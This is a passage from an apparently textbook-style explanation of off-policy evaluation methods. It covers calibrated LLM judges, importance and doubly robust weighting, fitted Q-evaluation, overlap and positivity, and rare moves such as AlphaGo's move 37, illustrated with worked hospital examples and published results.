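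In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this use of judges on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B. They compared it with a copy run with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model told to give bad answers. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the trusted grades came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. The experiment therefore measures how well a cheap AI judge can replace an expensive one, and doesn't measure how well it can replace human graders.

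Landesberg and Narayan have the expensive grader score a small share of the old model's responses, then fit a curve that converts the cheap judge's scores into expected trusted grades. The curve can also take response length into account, because judges tend to favour long answers. The evaluator applies the curve to the judge's scores for the new model's responses and averages the results. For the confidence intervals, they add a cross-fitted residual correction and refit the curve on many resampled datasets to account for uncertainty in the curve.

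Across different amounts of data, this direct method ranked 94.4% of model pairs correctly, and the doubly robust version ranked 94.1% correctly. Self-normalised importance sampling ranked only 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but ranking accuracy was still only 47% because smoothing could not make up for the old model having produced too few responses typical of the new ones. The computed probabilities were also unreliable. Even for the copy of the old model, the effective sample size before smoothing was 26% of the log, when it should have been nearly 100%.

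Using all the prompts and trusted grades for 5% of the responses, the method ordered 99% of pairs of models correctly. It cost $4.05, compared with $55 for grading everything with GPT-5. But the unadjusted judge already ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly on average, and four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad model. Calibration mattered more for estimating how good each model was, cutting the typical error by 72%. About 95% of the calibrated 95% intervals contained the true value, compared with none of the unadjusted judge's.

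The curve may not hold for a new model, even on the same prompts, if that model writes in a way that misleads the judge. Landesberg and Narayan recommend grading 50 to 200 of each new model's responses and testing whether the average residual is zero. The deliberately bad model failed this test because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on programming problems, where running the code gave the correct grades, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points. Passing the residual test rules out only a detectable average error, since the judge may overrate some kinds of response and underrate others.

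### When only the old model has human grades

Xiang and colleagues address the case where people have graded only an older model's responses. They use an embedding, which represents each prompt and response as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They then weight the graded responses so that, as a group, they resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible. This technique, called *optimal transport*, minimises the total distance needed to move one set of points onto the other. In the simplest form, each new response's share of the weight goes to the most similar graded response. If 30 of 1,000 new responses are closest to the same graded one, that response gets 3% of the weight. The estimate is the average judge score plus the weighted residuals.

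This method doesn't need response probabilities, but it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar meanings. It also still needs a form of overlap, because every kind of response the new model gives must be similar in meaning to a graded response.

In one test, Xiang and colleagues used human preferences from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo to a set of weaker models. They based the estimates on 1,600 graded comparisons involving a different model, Koala 13B. In another test, they used data from the RewardBench 2 benchmark to estimate the same rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from comparisons involving three other models. A learned combination of five small language models served as the judge. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

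| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, adjusted (PPI++) | 30.1 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Weighting by similarity | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| One large judge (DeepSeek-V3.1), uncorrected | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |

The adjusted version, PPI++, relies less on the judge when the judge's scores correlate weakly with human grades. This is sensible if both sets of responses come from the same model. Here it pulls the estimate towards the results in the graded comparisons, which probably explains the large errors. The importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates used weights estimated by a classifier because the response probabilities were unavailable.

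The advantage of weighting by similarity depended on how the researchers represented the text. When they replaced the embedding with simple word counts, the doubly robust estimator's error for GPT-4 fell from 8.8 points to 2.3, compared with 1.3 for weighting by similarity. With majority voting among the judges, the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error for GPT-4, at 10.5 points compared with 11.4.

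In simulations, the error grew as the new model moved away from the graded data. With 1,000 graded cases, the average error was 0.2 for a moderate shift, where the true value was about 4, and 2.7 for a large shift, where the true value was about 8. Prediction-powered inference did worse, with errors of 2.1 and 6.0. The simulations favoured weighting by similarity, because the researchers measured distance using the exact features that determined the outcome.

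### Choosing the best of many responses

For one common kind of policy, evaluators can find the importance weights without knowing any response probabilities. *Best-of-N sampling* generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one that a scoring program rates highest. Suppose a logged response scores higher than a fraction F of the model's responses to that prompt, and ties are negligible. It could occupy any of the N places in the batch, and it wins if the other N − 1 responses all score lower. Its weight is therefore

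w = N × F^(N−1)

In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate F by generating more responses and counting how many score lower. They also use these extra responses to compute the outcome model's predictions for every value of N under consideration.

With N = 2, a response of median rank has weight 1 and the highest possible weight is 2. With N = 256, a median response has a weight near 0, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20, and the best has a weight near 256, so few cases in the log are useful. In a test on school mathematics problems, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

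The test used three small language models and two scoring programs. For each prompt, the researchers revealed whether one randomly chosen response was correct, and repeated this 500 times. At N = 256, the direct method had the smallest typical error in all six combinations of model and scoring program, between 1.3 and 9.7 percentage points. The typical error was between 4.0 and 10.2 points for the doubly robust estimator and between 15.6 and 19.8 for importance sampling. But the direct method's 95% intervals never contained the true value, because nearly all of its error was bias and its intervals were less than one point wide. Without the true answers, an evaluator could not have known whether the bias was 1 point or 10.

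The doubly robust estimator had almost no bias, but at N = 256 its 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time. The importance sampling intervals contained it 92% to 95% of the time, but they were 63 to 74 points wide, too wide to be useful for most decisions. At smaller N, the doubly robust intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

In a simulation, Schweisthal and colleagues gave the estimators an outcome model that overrated rare, poor responses by about 40 points. At N = 8, the doubly robust interval was 5.2 points wide, compared with 9.7 for importance sampling. At N = 256, the policy mostly chose those rare responses, and the doubly robust interval was wider, at 45.5 points compared with 37.7. The model's errors on those responses were larger than the outcomes it was predicting, so using it added noise. The direct method, which does not correct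 the model's predictions, overestimated the policy's value by 37 points.

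## Policies that make many decisions in sequence

The estimators so far assume one decision per case. When a doctor makes many decisions about the same patient, the record is a *trajectory*:

s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …

The *state* sₜ is everything the record shows just before decision t, and it takes the place of the context in earlier sections. The action is aₜ, and the *reward* rₜ is the part of the outcome that follows that decision. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions. A policy's value is now the average total reward when it makes all H decisions. For long horizons, researchers often multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

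A hypothetical log covers 10,000 patients who each stay in hospital for 13 days. Each morning a patient is either stable or unstable, and the logging policy uses a fair coin toss to decide whether to give a drug. Whatever the patient's condition that day, the chance of being stable the next morning is 90% with the drug and 60% without it. Each stable morning earns a reward of 1. The target policy gives the drug every day, so its value is 13 × 0.9 = 11.7 stable mornings, compared with 9.75 for the logging policy.

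### Trajectory weights

The importance weight of a whole trajectory is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. The patient's chances of improving or worsening appear in both probabilities and cancel, which leaves the product of the single-step weights:

W = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

In the example, each step contributes a factor of 2 if the patient received the drug and 0 otherwise, so only patients who received it on all 13 days count toward the estimate. They make up one trajectory in 2¹³ = 8,192. The log probably contains one or two of them, and there is a 30% chance that it contains none.

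Small differences between policies also accumulate over many steps, such as the tokens of a long response. If the target policy gives the drug 60% of the time and the logging policy gave it 50% of the time, each step's weight is 1.2 or 0.8. The effective sample size is then about 60% of the log over 13 steps, 2% over 100 steps and 0.006% over 250 steps.

*Per-decision weighting* reduces the problem slightly. Today's reward can't depend on tomorrow's action, so each reward needs only the product of the weights up to its own step, Wₜ:

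V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ Wᵢ,ₜ rᵢ,ₜ

With per-decision weighting, about 5,000 patients contribute to the estimate for the first day and 2,500 to the second, but still only one or two to the last. The method makes no difference if the only outcome is survival at the end of the stay.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

The direct method also extends to sequences. The *Q-function* Qₜ(s, a) is the average total reward from step t onwards if the patient is in state s, receives action a, and the target policy makes every later decision. *Fitted Q-evaluation* estimates it by working backwards:

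1. At the last decision, fit a regression that predicts the reward from the state and action.
2. Go back one step. For each logged case, add the reward at that step to the total that the previous regression predicts from the next state onwards, averaged over the target policy's actions there.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this sum from the state and action at the earlier step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first decision.
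5. Average the first step's predictions over the patients' starting states and the target policy's first actions.

On day 13 of the example, the regression predicts 0.9 with the drug and 0.6 without it. On day 12, the sum averages 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for patients who received the drug and 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 for the others. Each earlier day adds another 0.9, so the estimate on day 1 is 11.7. Half of each day's records help to predict what the drug does, and no patient needs to have received it for 13 days in a row. The method can therefore estimate the value of a course of treatment that no patient has had, by combining short pieces of different patients' records.

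The price is that each regression treats the previous one's predictions as if they were data, so errors pass backwards through the steps. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust correction to sequences. If v̂ₜ(s) is the predicted total from state s onwards under the target policy, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [v̂₀(sᵢ,₀) + Σₜ Wᵢ,ₜ (rᵢ,ₜ + v̂ₜ₊₁(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − Q̂ₜ(sᵢ,ₜ, aᵢ,ₜ))]

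The inner bracket is the residual for each step. The estimate is unbiased when the propensities are known, but it still uses trajectory weights. Even a perfect Q-function can't predict which mornings the drug will fail, and the estimator multiplies those chance failures by weights of up to 8,192. With a perfect Q-function, the standard error in the example is 0.38 stable mornings, but for a 26-day stay it would be 35 mornings, more than the length of the stay. Nearly every log would lack the rare trajectories that produce this large error, so the estimate would look more precise than it is.

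### Weighting by visits to each state

A process has the *Markov property* if the current state and action determine the chances of what happens next, however the patient reached that state. The example has this property, so an evaluator doesn't need to match a patient's whole history. It is enough to correct for how often each policy brings patients to a given state and action at step t:

ρₜ(s, a) = (target policy's probability of s and a at step t) / (logging policy's probability of the same)

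From the second morning on, 90% of patients would be stable under the target policy, compared with 75% in the log. A stable patient who receives the drug has a weight of (0.90 / 0.75) × 2 = 2.4, and an unstable patient who receives it has a weight of (0.10 / 0.25) × 2 = 0.8. Half of the records from day 13 now have nonzero weight, instead of one in 8,192.

The log doesn't show how often the target policy would visit each state, because that policy never ran. When there are only a few states, an evaluator can start with the patients' states on the first morning, use the target policy's action probabilities and the logged transition rates to predict their states on the second morning, and continue day by day. For larger problems, methods such as *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) estimate the ratio from an equation that links visits at one step to visits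 at the next.

In *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) replace Wₜ in the doubly robust formula with these visitation weights, and the estimate remains doubly robust. When the weights and the Q-function are both known exactly, the standard error in the example falls from 0.38 to 0.016 mornings. For a 26-day stay, it falls from 35 to 0.023 mornings.

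They also proved that no cleverer estimator could close this gap without the Markov property. An *efficiency bound* is the lowest variance, multiplied by the number of trajectories, that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. Let C be the largest possible single-step weight, C′ the largest visitation weight and R the largest reward. The bound is then

- at most C′R²H² if the process is Markov
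- at most CᴴR²H² in general.

The general bound grows exponentially with the horizon as long as the two policies keep differing and the outcomes stay unpredictable. The Markov bound grows only with the square of the horizon, provided C′ doesn't also increase.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied processes that never end. Without the Markov property, they could guarantee accurate estimates only if the trajectory weights grow more slowly than 1/γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, this means the target policy can make any action at most about 1% more likely at each step than the logging policy does. But if the process is Markov and follows the same rules at every step, the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of logged decisions, so a single very long trajectory can be enough. This also requires bounded visitation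 weights and a starting state whose influence gradually fades.

### When the state leaves something out

Suppose patients become tolerant to the drug after about ten doses, and the record shows only whether they are stable. By day 13, patients in the log have had six earlier doses on average, while the target policy would have given them twelve. Fitted Q-evaluation and visitation weighting would both predict the drug's effect mostly from patients who are not yet tolerant.

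Adding the number of earlier doses to the state makes the Markov assumption hold again but leaves little data for some states. Only one patient in 4,096 has had twelve doses by day 13, and half of those receive a thirteenth, so the weight is 8,192 again. Kallus and Uehara note that any process becomes Markov if the state contains the entire history, and that the exponential bound then returns. If only the last three days' doses matter, the weight is 16. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much of the past affects the future, because the log can support long horizons only if little of it does.

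Trajectory weighting doesn't need the Markov property, so it remains valid with an incomplete state if the propensities are correct and there is no hidden confounding. Its variance may be enormous, but the alternative is to assume the Markov property, which may not hold.

### Why a correct linear form is not enough

Knowing the form of the Q-function can help an evaluator fill gaps in the log when a policy makes a single decision. Suppose the function is a weighted sum of d *features*, which are known numbers that describe each state and action. Ordinary regression can then estimate the weights from a moderate amount of data, as long as every feature varies in the log. The fitted weights apply even to states that the log doesn't contain.

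Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that evaluating a policy that makes H decisions in sequence may take on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records, where d is the number of features. This holds for any method that estimates the policy's value with useful accuracy, even if every policy's value is a linear function of the features and the log covers all the features evenly.

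The proof constructs a problem with d/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state that never appears in the log. The features force the special state's value to be √(d/2) times that of an ordinary state. One of the two actions in an ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so this factor compounds at every step. The policy under evaluation starts in a special state, but the only informative rewards in the log are +1 or −1 in the ordinary states at the end.

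With 20 features and 10 steps, the policy's value is 1 if the final reward is +1 in 50.0005% of cases, and 0 if it is +1 in exactly 50%. Distinguishing these two possibilities takes on the order of ten billion records, although the problem has only 110 states. Fitted Q-evaluation with linear regression is unbiased here, but each step backwards multiplies its sampling error by √10.

This doesn't contradict the polynomial bound, which assumes that the log reaches every state the target policy would. Wang and colleagues show that either of two conditions avoids the problem. The first is that the log resembles the target policy's behaviour closely enough that errors grow little at each step. The second is *completeness*, which means that the regression can exactly represent the sums in step 2 for any later predictions it might have produced, including wrong ones. Completeness is a much stronger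 requirement than being able to represent the right answer. The construction is a worst case, so real problems may be easier, but a good fit to the features does not prove that they are.

### Benchmark results

Two large comparisons in 2021 tested the methods in simulated environments, where researchers could run the target policies and measure their true values. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 methods in eight environments, using a software suite called COBS. No method was consistently the best. The most reliable one combined fitted Q-evaluation with a doubly robust correction, switching between them along the trajectory. Its error was within 10% of the best method's in only 30% of the conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q-evaluation alone.

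In one COBS experiment, Voloshin and colleagues started with a short horizon and similar policies, then either lengthened the horizon or made the policies less alike, keeping the largest possible trajectory weight the same in both cases. Lengthening the horizon made estimates 10 times less accurate, while making the policies less alike made them 100 times less accurate. When they hid part of the state, methods that combined weighting with predictions did substantially better than predictions alone. In Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000 steps, none of the prediction methods convincingly beat the average reward in the log.

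Fu, Norouzi and colleagues introduced the DOPE benchmark, which consists mostly of simulated robot control tasks, in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021). They measured *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order, 0 if the estimated order is unrelated to the right one, and −1 if it is reversed. The rank correlation was 0.69 on tasks where the logs covered many situations and the target policies had been trained on those same logs. It was 0.25 on tasks with narrower logs and separately trained policies. No method came close to perfect accuracy on any measure.

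The methods also failed in different ways. At its worst, fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated the value of poor policies, while learned simulators of the environment gave all policies similar values. The first error could lead an evaluator to choose a poor policy, and the second would give them no basis for choosing. Simulators had been among the weakest methods in the complex COBS environments but were among the best on DOPE's better-covered tasks. Fu and colleagues also found that design details such as network architecture made a significant difference.

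Two other studies from the period fit this pattern. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), rank correlation exceeded 0.9 on most tasks for policies trained to stay close to the logged behaviour, but was much lower on the hardest tasks for policies without that restriction. In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021), each of four standard estimators had a negative rank correlation on at least one of 12 tasks, so using its ranking to choose policies for such a task would tend to favour worse ones.

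Learned simulators have since improved. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes energy-based transition models, a type of simulator from 2024, as the state of the art on DOPE and significantly better than earlier methods. Choosing among fitted models is still difficult, because an evaluator can't simply pick the one that best predicts a held-out part of the log.

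*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why the obvious test of a Q-function can favor a wrong one. The test compares each prediction with the next reward plus the predicted total from the next state. But the squared difference also includes the random variation in that sum, which depends on the Q-function being tested. Suppose a treatment leads with equal chance to a good state, which then earns 10, or a bad state, which earns 0. The correct Q-function predicts 5 for the treatment, so its squared error is 25 at the first step and 0 at the second. A wrong Q-function that also predicts 5 for the treatment, but values the good state at 7.5 and the bad state at 2.5, has a squared error of 6.25 at each step. Its total error is half as large, so it scores better on the test.

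Their alternative multiplies each candidate's one-step errors by the difference between its predictions and another candidate's, then averages the products over held-out data. For the correct Q-function, this average should be near zero whichever candidate it is compared with. The method subtracts from each average a penalty that depends on the size of the difference, then picks the candidate whose largest result is smallest. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, it often beat an earlier tournament method. On the full DOPE data, the earlier method was slightly more accurate, but the gap was small compared with the error that remained under both.

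Applied studies often report several estimates. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses a learned simulator, fitted Q-evaluation, self-normalised importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator, because each balances bias and variance differently. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements would be, because they all use the same log and the doubly robust estimate also uses the fitted Q-function. The study also mixes a 5% share of uniformly random actions into its model of the doctors' policy. This keeps every estimated propensity above zero, but the log still contains no outcomes for treatments that no doctor gave.

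## Overlap and why new strategies lack it

Overlap is a condition on the policy that really made the decisions, not on an analyst's model of that policy. For every context x that occurs and every action a,

if π(a | x) > 0, then μ(a | x) > 0

Overlap is required in only one direction. The doctors can give treatments that the target policy never would, because those cases get weight 0. Statisticians also call overlap "positivity" or "common support".

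### Never and rarely

Suppose the doctors give treatment B to one mild patient in 1,000. A log with 500 mild patients then has a 61% chance of containing none who received B, in which case it would look like a log from doctors who never give B to mild patients. A log with 500,000 mild patients would contain about 500 who received B if the doctors give it at that rate, and none if they never give it.

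*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) connects this difference to the difference between identifying a value and estimating it. When the propensity is small, the value is identified but hard to estimate, and better estimators can help. For example, Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues replace each case's importance weight with the average weight of all cases that had the same outcome (*Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*). This never increases the variance when the weights are known exactly. But their method still assumes overlap, as every method that only reweights the log must.

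### Two worlds with the same log

No estimator can work from the log alone when the propensity is zero. To prove this, suppose the doctors never give B to mild patients, and imagine two worlds that differ only in what B would do for those patients. B would cure all of them in one world and none in the other. In both worlds, B cures half of the severe patients.

The probability of obtaining a particular log is

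Πᵢ p(xᵢ) μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) P(yᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ)

The worlds differ only in P(y | mild, B). A log that contains a mild patient on B has probability zero in both worlds, because μ(B | mild) = 0. The probability of any other log is a product that does not include P(y | mild, B), so every log has the same probability in both worlds.

An estimator is a rule that turns a log into a number, so its estimates have the same distribution in both worlds. Yet "always B" has value 0.75 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. Any estimate v must satisfy

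|v − 0.75| + |v − 0.25| ≥ 0.5

The average errors in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 0.5, so in at least one world the average error is 0.25 or more. This limit holds for any number of patients and any estimator, however powerful its learning algorithm.

Testing a model's predictions on held-out cases doesn't help either. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a counter-example in which a first measurement is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the second measurement equals the first, plus 1 if the person was treated. Nobody in the log was treated. A rule that predicts the first measurement for untreated people and 0 for treated people fits this log perfectly, including any held-out cases, although treated people would average 1.5.

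An evaluator can tell the two worlds apart only with information from outside the log, such as a trial or knowledge of how the drug works. Without it, the evaluator can still say that the value of "always B" lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and a later section develops bounds of this kind. If a treatment is impossible for certain patients, it is hard to say what their outcome under it would even mean. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a philosophic difficulty.

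### What estimators fill in

Most estimators return a number anyway. The table shows the results of several of them on a log in which all 500 mild patients received A and the severe patients received the same treatments as before. B's true success rate for mild patients is 95%, so the correct answer is 0.725.

| Method | Implied success rate of B for mild patients | Estimate for "always B" |
|---|---|---|
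| Importance sampling, success = 1 and failure = 0 | 0% | 0.25 |
| Importance sampling, success = 0 and failure = −1, converted back | 100% | 0.75 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 50% | 0.50 |
| Outcome model in which B adds the same number of points for everyone | 100% | 0.75 |
| Outcome model in which B multiplies everyone's odds of success equally | 93% | 0.716 |

Importance sampling treats every missing outcome as zero, so its estimate depends on the numbers the analyst assigns to success and failure. Self-normalising assigns mild patients the success rate of the severe patients who received B. The two outcome models fit the log equally well, so the log provides no evidence that the second is closer to the truth. The doubly robust estimator gives the same estimate as the outcome model it uses, because the log contains no residuals for mild patients on B.

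Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that the bias of importance sampling is the negative of the average reward it misses on unsupported actions, and that this can lead a program to choose the wrong policy even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy has value −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time and each of those earns −1, importance sampling counts those rewards as 0 and estimates the bad policy's value as −0.1, the same as the good policy's true value.

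The usual error bars don't show when support is missing. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* points out that if a log contains only actions the target policy would never take, the importance-sampling estimate is zero with zero variance. The average weight is more informative. Sachdeva and colleagues showed that the expected average weight and the share of the target policy's actions that lack support add up to 1. In the example above, the average weight is 0.5, so half of the target policy's decisions have no support. However, the average would also be 0.5 if the doctors gave B to one mild patient in 1,000 and none of those who got B appeared in the log.

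Sachdeva and colleagues tested possible remedies by training new policies on artificial logs made from image-classification and credit-card data. They first set every logging propensity below 1% to zero. Banning unsupported actions worked poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Doubly robust training worked well until the researchers withheld inputs from the outcome model. Limiting how often the new policy could take unsupported actions worked well throughout and needed no outcome model. This limit keeps a new policy close to what the log can support, but it can't be used to estimate the value of a policy that goes beyond that support.

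### Why richer contexts make overlap harder

In the original hospital log, recording severity removed the confounding. Analysts often add more information to the chart for the same reason, since a factor recorded there is no longer hidden. But D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that a fuller chart also makes the doctors' choices easier to predict. If the chart predicts a choice perfectly, the other treatment has zero propensity.

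Suppose half of all patients received treatment A and half received treatment B, and each patient's chart lists 101 independent yes-or-no facts. Each fact is true for 60% of the patients on B and 40% of those on A, so any single fact is weak evidence of which treatment a patient received. An analyst using all 101 facts could guess the treatment correctly about 98% of the time. Given the chart of a typical patient on A, the probability of receiving B is below 1 in 2,000. Every propensity is still above zero, but many of the weights would be very large.

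Many modern estimators therefore need *strict overlap*, meaning every propensity lies between some fixed η and 1 − η. Without strict overlap or further assumptions about the outcomes, no estimator can guarantee errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. D'Amour and colleagues proved that under strict overlap, no one can guess the treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. They also showed that the share of patients with at least a chance c of each treatment can't exceed the lowest possible error rate for guessing the treatment, divided by c. If that error rate is 2%, at most 20% of patients have at least a 10% chance of each treatment.

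Strict overlap also limits how much the two groups of patients can differ. If the treatments are equally common, every patient has at least a 10% chance of each, and the chart contains p uncorrelated measurements, the groups' averages can differ by at most 2.67/√p standard deviations per measurement. The limit is 0.27 for 100 measurements and 0.027 for 10,000. Doctors who treat sicker patients differently are unlikely to produce groups that similar unless most of the measurements are unrelated to their decisions.

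Analysts often drop patients whose treatment was nearly certain. The estimate then describes only patients whose treatment was in doubt, unless the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Analysts can also assume that the doctors relied on a short summary of the chart. Overlap then has to hold only for that summary, but the summary must contain every factor that could confound the comparison. If software randomises the decisions with known probabilities, adding facts to the chart doesn't change those probabilities.

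### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game.

If human players are the logging policy and a program that always plays this move is the target policy, the move has an importance weight of 10,000. Seeing humans try it 100 times would take about a million comparable positions. Even then, if they won about half of those games, the standard error of the win rate would be 5 percentage points, which may be larger than the move's effect on the win rate.

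Comparable positions are also hard to find. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the number of possible boards at 10^170, so the exact position had almost certainly never occurred before. The 1 in 10,000 must therefore be a prediction from a model of human play rather than a count. Google DeepMind had trained such a model, one of AlphaGo's networks, on 30 million moves by human experts until it predicted the human move 57% of the time, according to Google's blog post *AlphaGo*.

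The value of a move also depends on what the player does next. A human who happened to play move 37 would have continued like a human, so the result would not show what the move was worth to AlphaGo. An evaluator would need games that include the later moves of AlphaGo's plan. If humans play each move in a plan with probability 1 in 10,000, they would complete a two-move plan once in 100 million opportunities and a three-move plan once in a trillion. Even if all 30 million positions in the training data had been comparable to this one, humans would have played the first move about 3,000 times and followed it with the second an expected 0.3 times.

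Experts avoid moves that they expect to lose, so most moves with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played are probably mistakes. But Google gave the same odds for Lee Sedol's move 78 in his fourth game against AlphaGo, which helped him win it. The importance weight is the same whether a rare move is brilliant or terrible, because it depends on how often each policy takes the action, not on how well the action works. If nobody has ever tried a strategy, the log is equally likely whether the strategy would succeed or fail, so a policy can be hard to evaluate simply because it is new.

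AlphaGo's developers could measure how well it played without using human games, because the program could play thousands of games against versions of itself. This worked because the rules of Go can be simulated perfectly, whereas a hospital has no perfect simulator of its patients. A later section covers what simulators can add in other settings.

### Grouping actions by their features

An evaluator who has no outcomes for an action may have outcomes for similar ones. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes one method that groups similar actions and replaces each action's propensity with its group's. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, describe each action by features e, such as a film's genre or a drug's active ingredient, and weight each case by

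w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, μ)

The importance weight is how often the target policy would produce the action's features in context x, divided by how often the logging policy did. Overlap has to hold only for these features, but the method assumes that the action affects the outcome only through them.

Suppose no mild patient received B, but some received C, which has the same active ingredient. If the ingredient alone determines the outcome, C's success rate can replace B's. But if C has a lower dose and cures 80% of mild patients, while B would cure 95%, using C's rate gives an estimate of 0.65 for "always B" instead of 0.725, and B appears no better than A. Recording the dose as a feature would remove this error but bring back the lack of overlap.

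Saito and Joachims acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify from a log. In their simulations with 10,000 cases, importance sampling's mean squared error was 1.4 times as large as their method's with 10 actions and 12.4 times as large with 5,000. Removing up to 900 of 1,000 actions from the log did not affect their method when it had the exact feature weights, but made it less accurate when it had to estimate them. The features fully determined the average outcomes in these simulations. On data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, the method chose its features automatically and was more accurate than importance sampling in about 80% of runs. That log came from a policy that recommended items uniformly at random, so it contained no unsupported actions on which to test the method.

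*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi et al., 2026) distinguishes actions that have zero propensity in some contexts from new actions, which have zero propensity in all of them. Its example of a new action is a film thumbnail that combines familiar characters, title positions and title sizes in a way nobody has used before. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the outcome in a given context, an evaluator can estimate the outcome of a new combination by adding up the effects of its features. With five features that each have three possible values, the log needs to cover 15 feature values instead of 243 combinations.

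The assumption fails if the features interact, as when two drugs are safe alone but dangerous together. Kishimoto and colleagues allow interactions among a chosen few features, but the log must then cover every combination of those features. In a simulation, policies trained this way gradually got worse as the interactions among all five features grew stronger. They also tested methods on a nearly complete record of how long 1,411 people watched each of 3,327 videos. Two simpler methods, one that assumed no interactions and one that used ordinary regression on the features, chose among new videos no better than random selection. A method that combined limited interactions with doubly robust training did better.

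New strategies are especially likely to violate these assumptions. Placing a stone is an ordinary action in Go, but the value of AlphaGo's move 37 came from how it worked with the other stones on the board. A description broad enough to match it with common human moves would probably leave out what made it good.

### Evaluating small changes to the old policy

Another way to avoid the problem is to evaluate only policies that stay close to the log. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies everyone's odds of receiving a treatment by a number δ. If the old probability was μ, the new one is

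q = δμ / (δμ + 1 − μ)

With δ = 1.5, a 50% chance of treatment becomes 60%, and a 5% chance becomes 7.3%. A chance of zero stays at zero, so the new policy never takes an action the old one couldn't have taken, and overlap holds automatically. The method still assumes that there is no hidden confounding and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

In the original hospital log, δ = 1.5 would raise mild patients' chance of B from 20% to 27% and severe patients' chance from 80% to 86%. The largest weight would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for "always B". The overall success rate would rise from 69.5% to 70.0%, while giving everyone B would raise it to 72.5%.

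Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to decisions with more than two options and to long sequences of decisions. They note that small changes are also easier to carry out. For example, asking elderly people to exercise a few minutes more than they already do is more realistic than assigning everyone the same amount. For two treatments, the weight at each step is at most δ or 1/δ, whichever is larger. The weights can still multiply over a sequence, so accurate estimates over long horizons again depend on the Markov property.

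These methods estimate a different quantity from the original one. If the doctors never give B to mild patients, even an enormous δ leaves those patients on A, and the value approaches 0.70, the success rate if only severe patients receive B. Kennedy calls the approach more descriptive than prescriptive because it shows how outcomes change as a treatment becomes more or less common but is less useful for finding the best policy. For move 37, δ = 1.5 would raise the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, which is almost no help in evaluating a program that always plays it.

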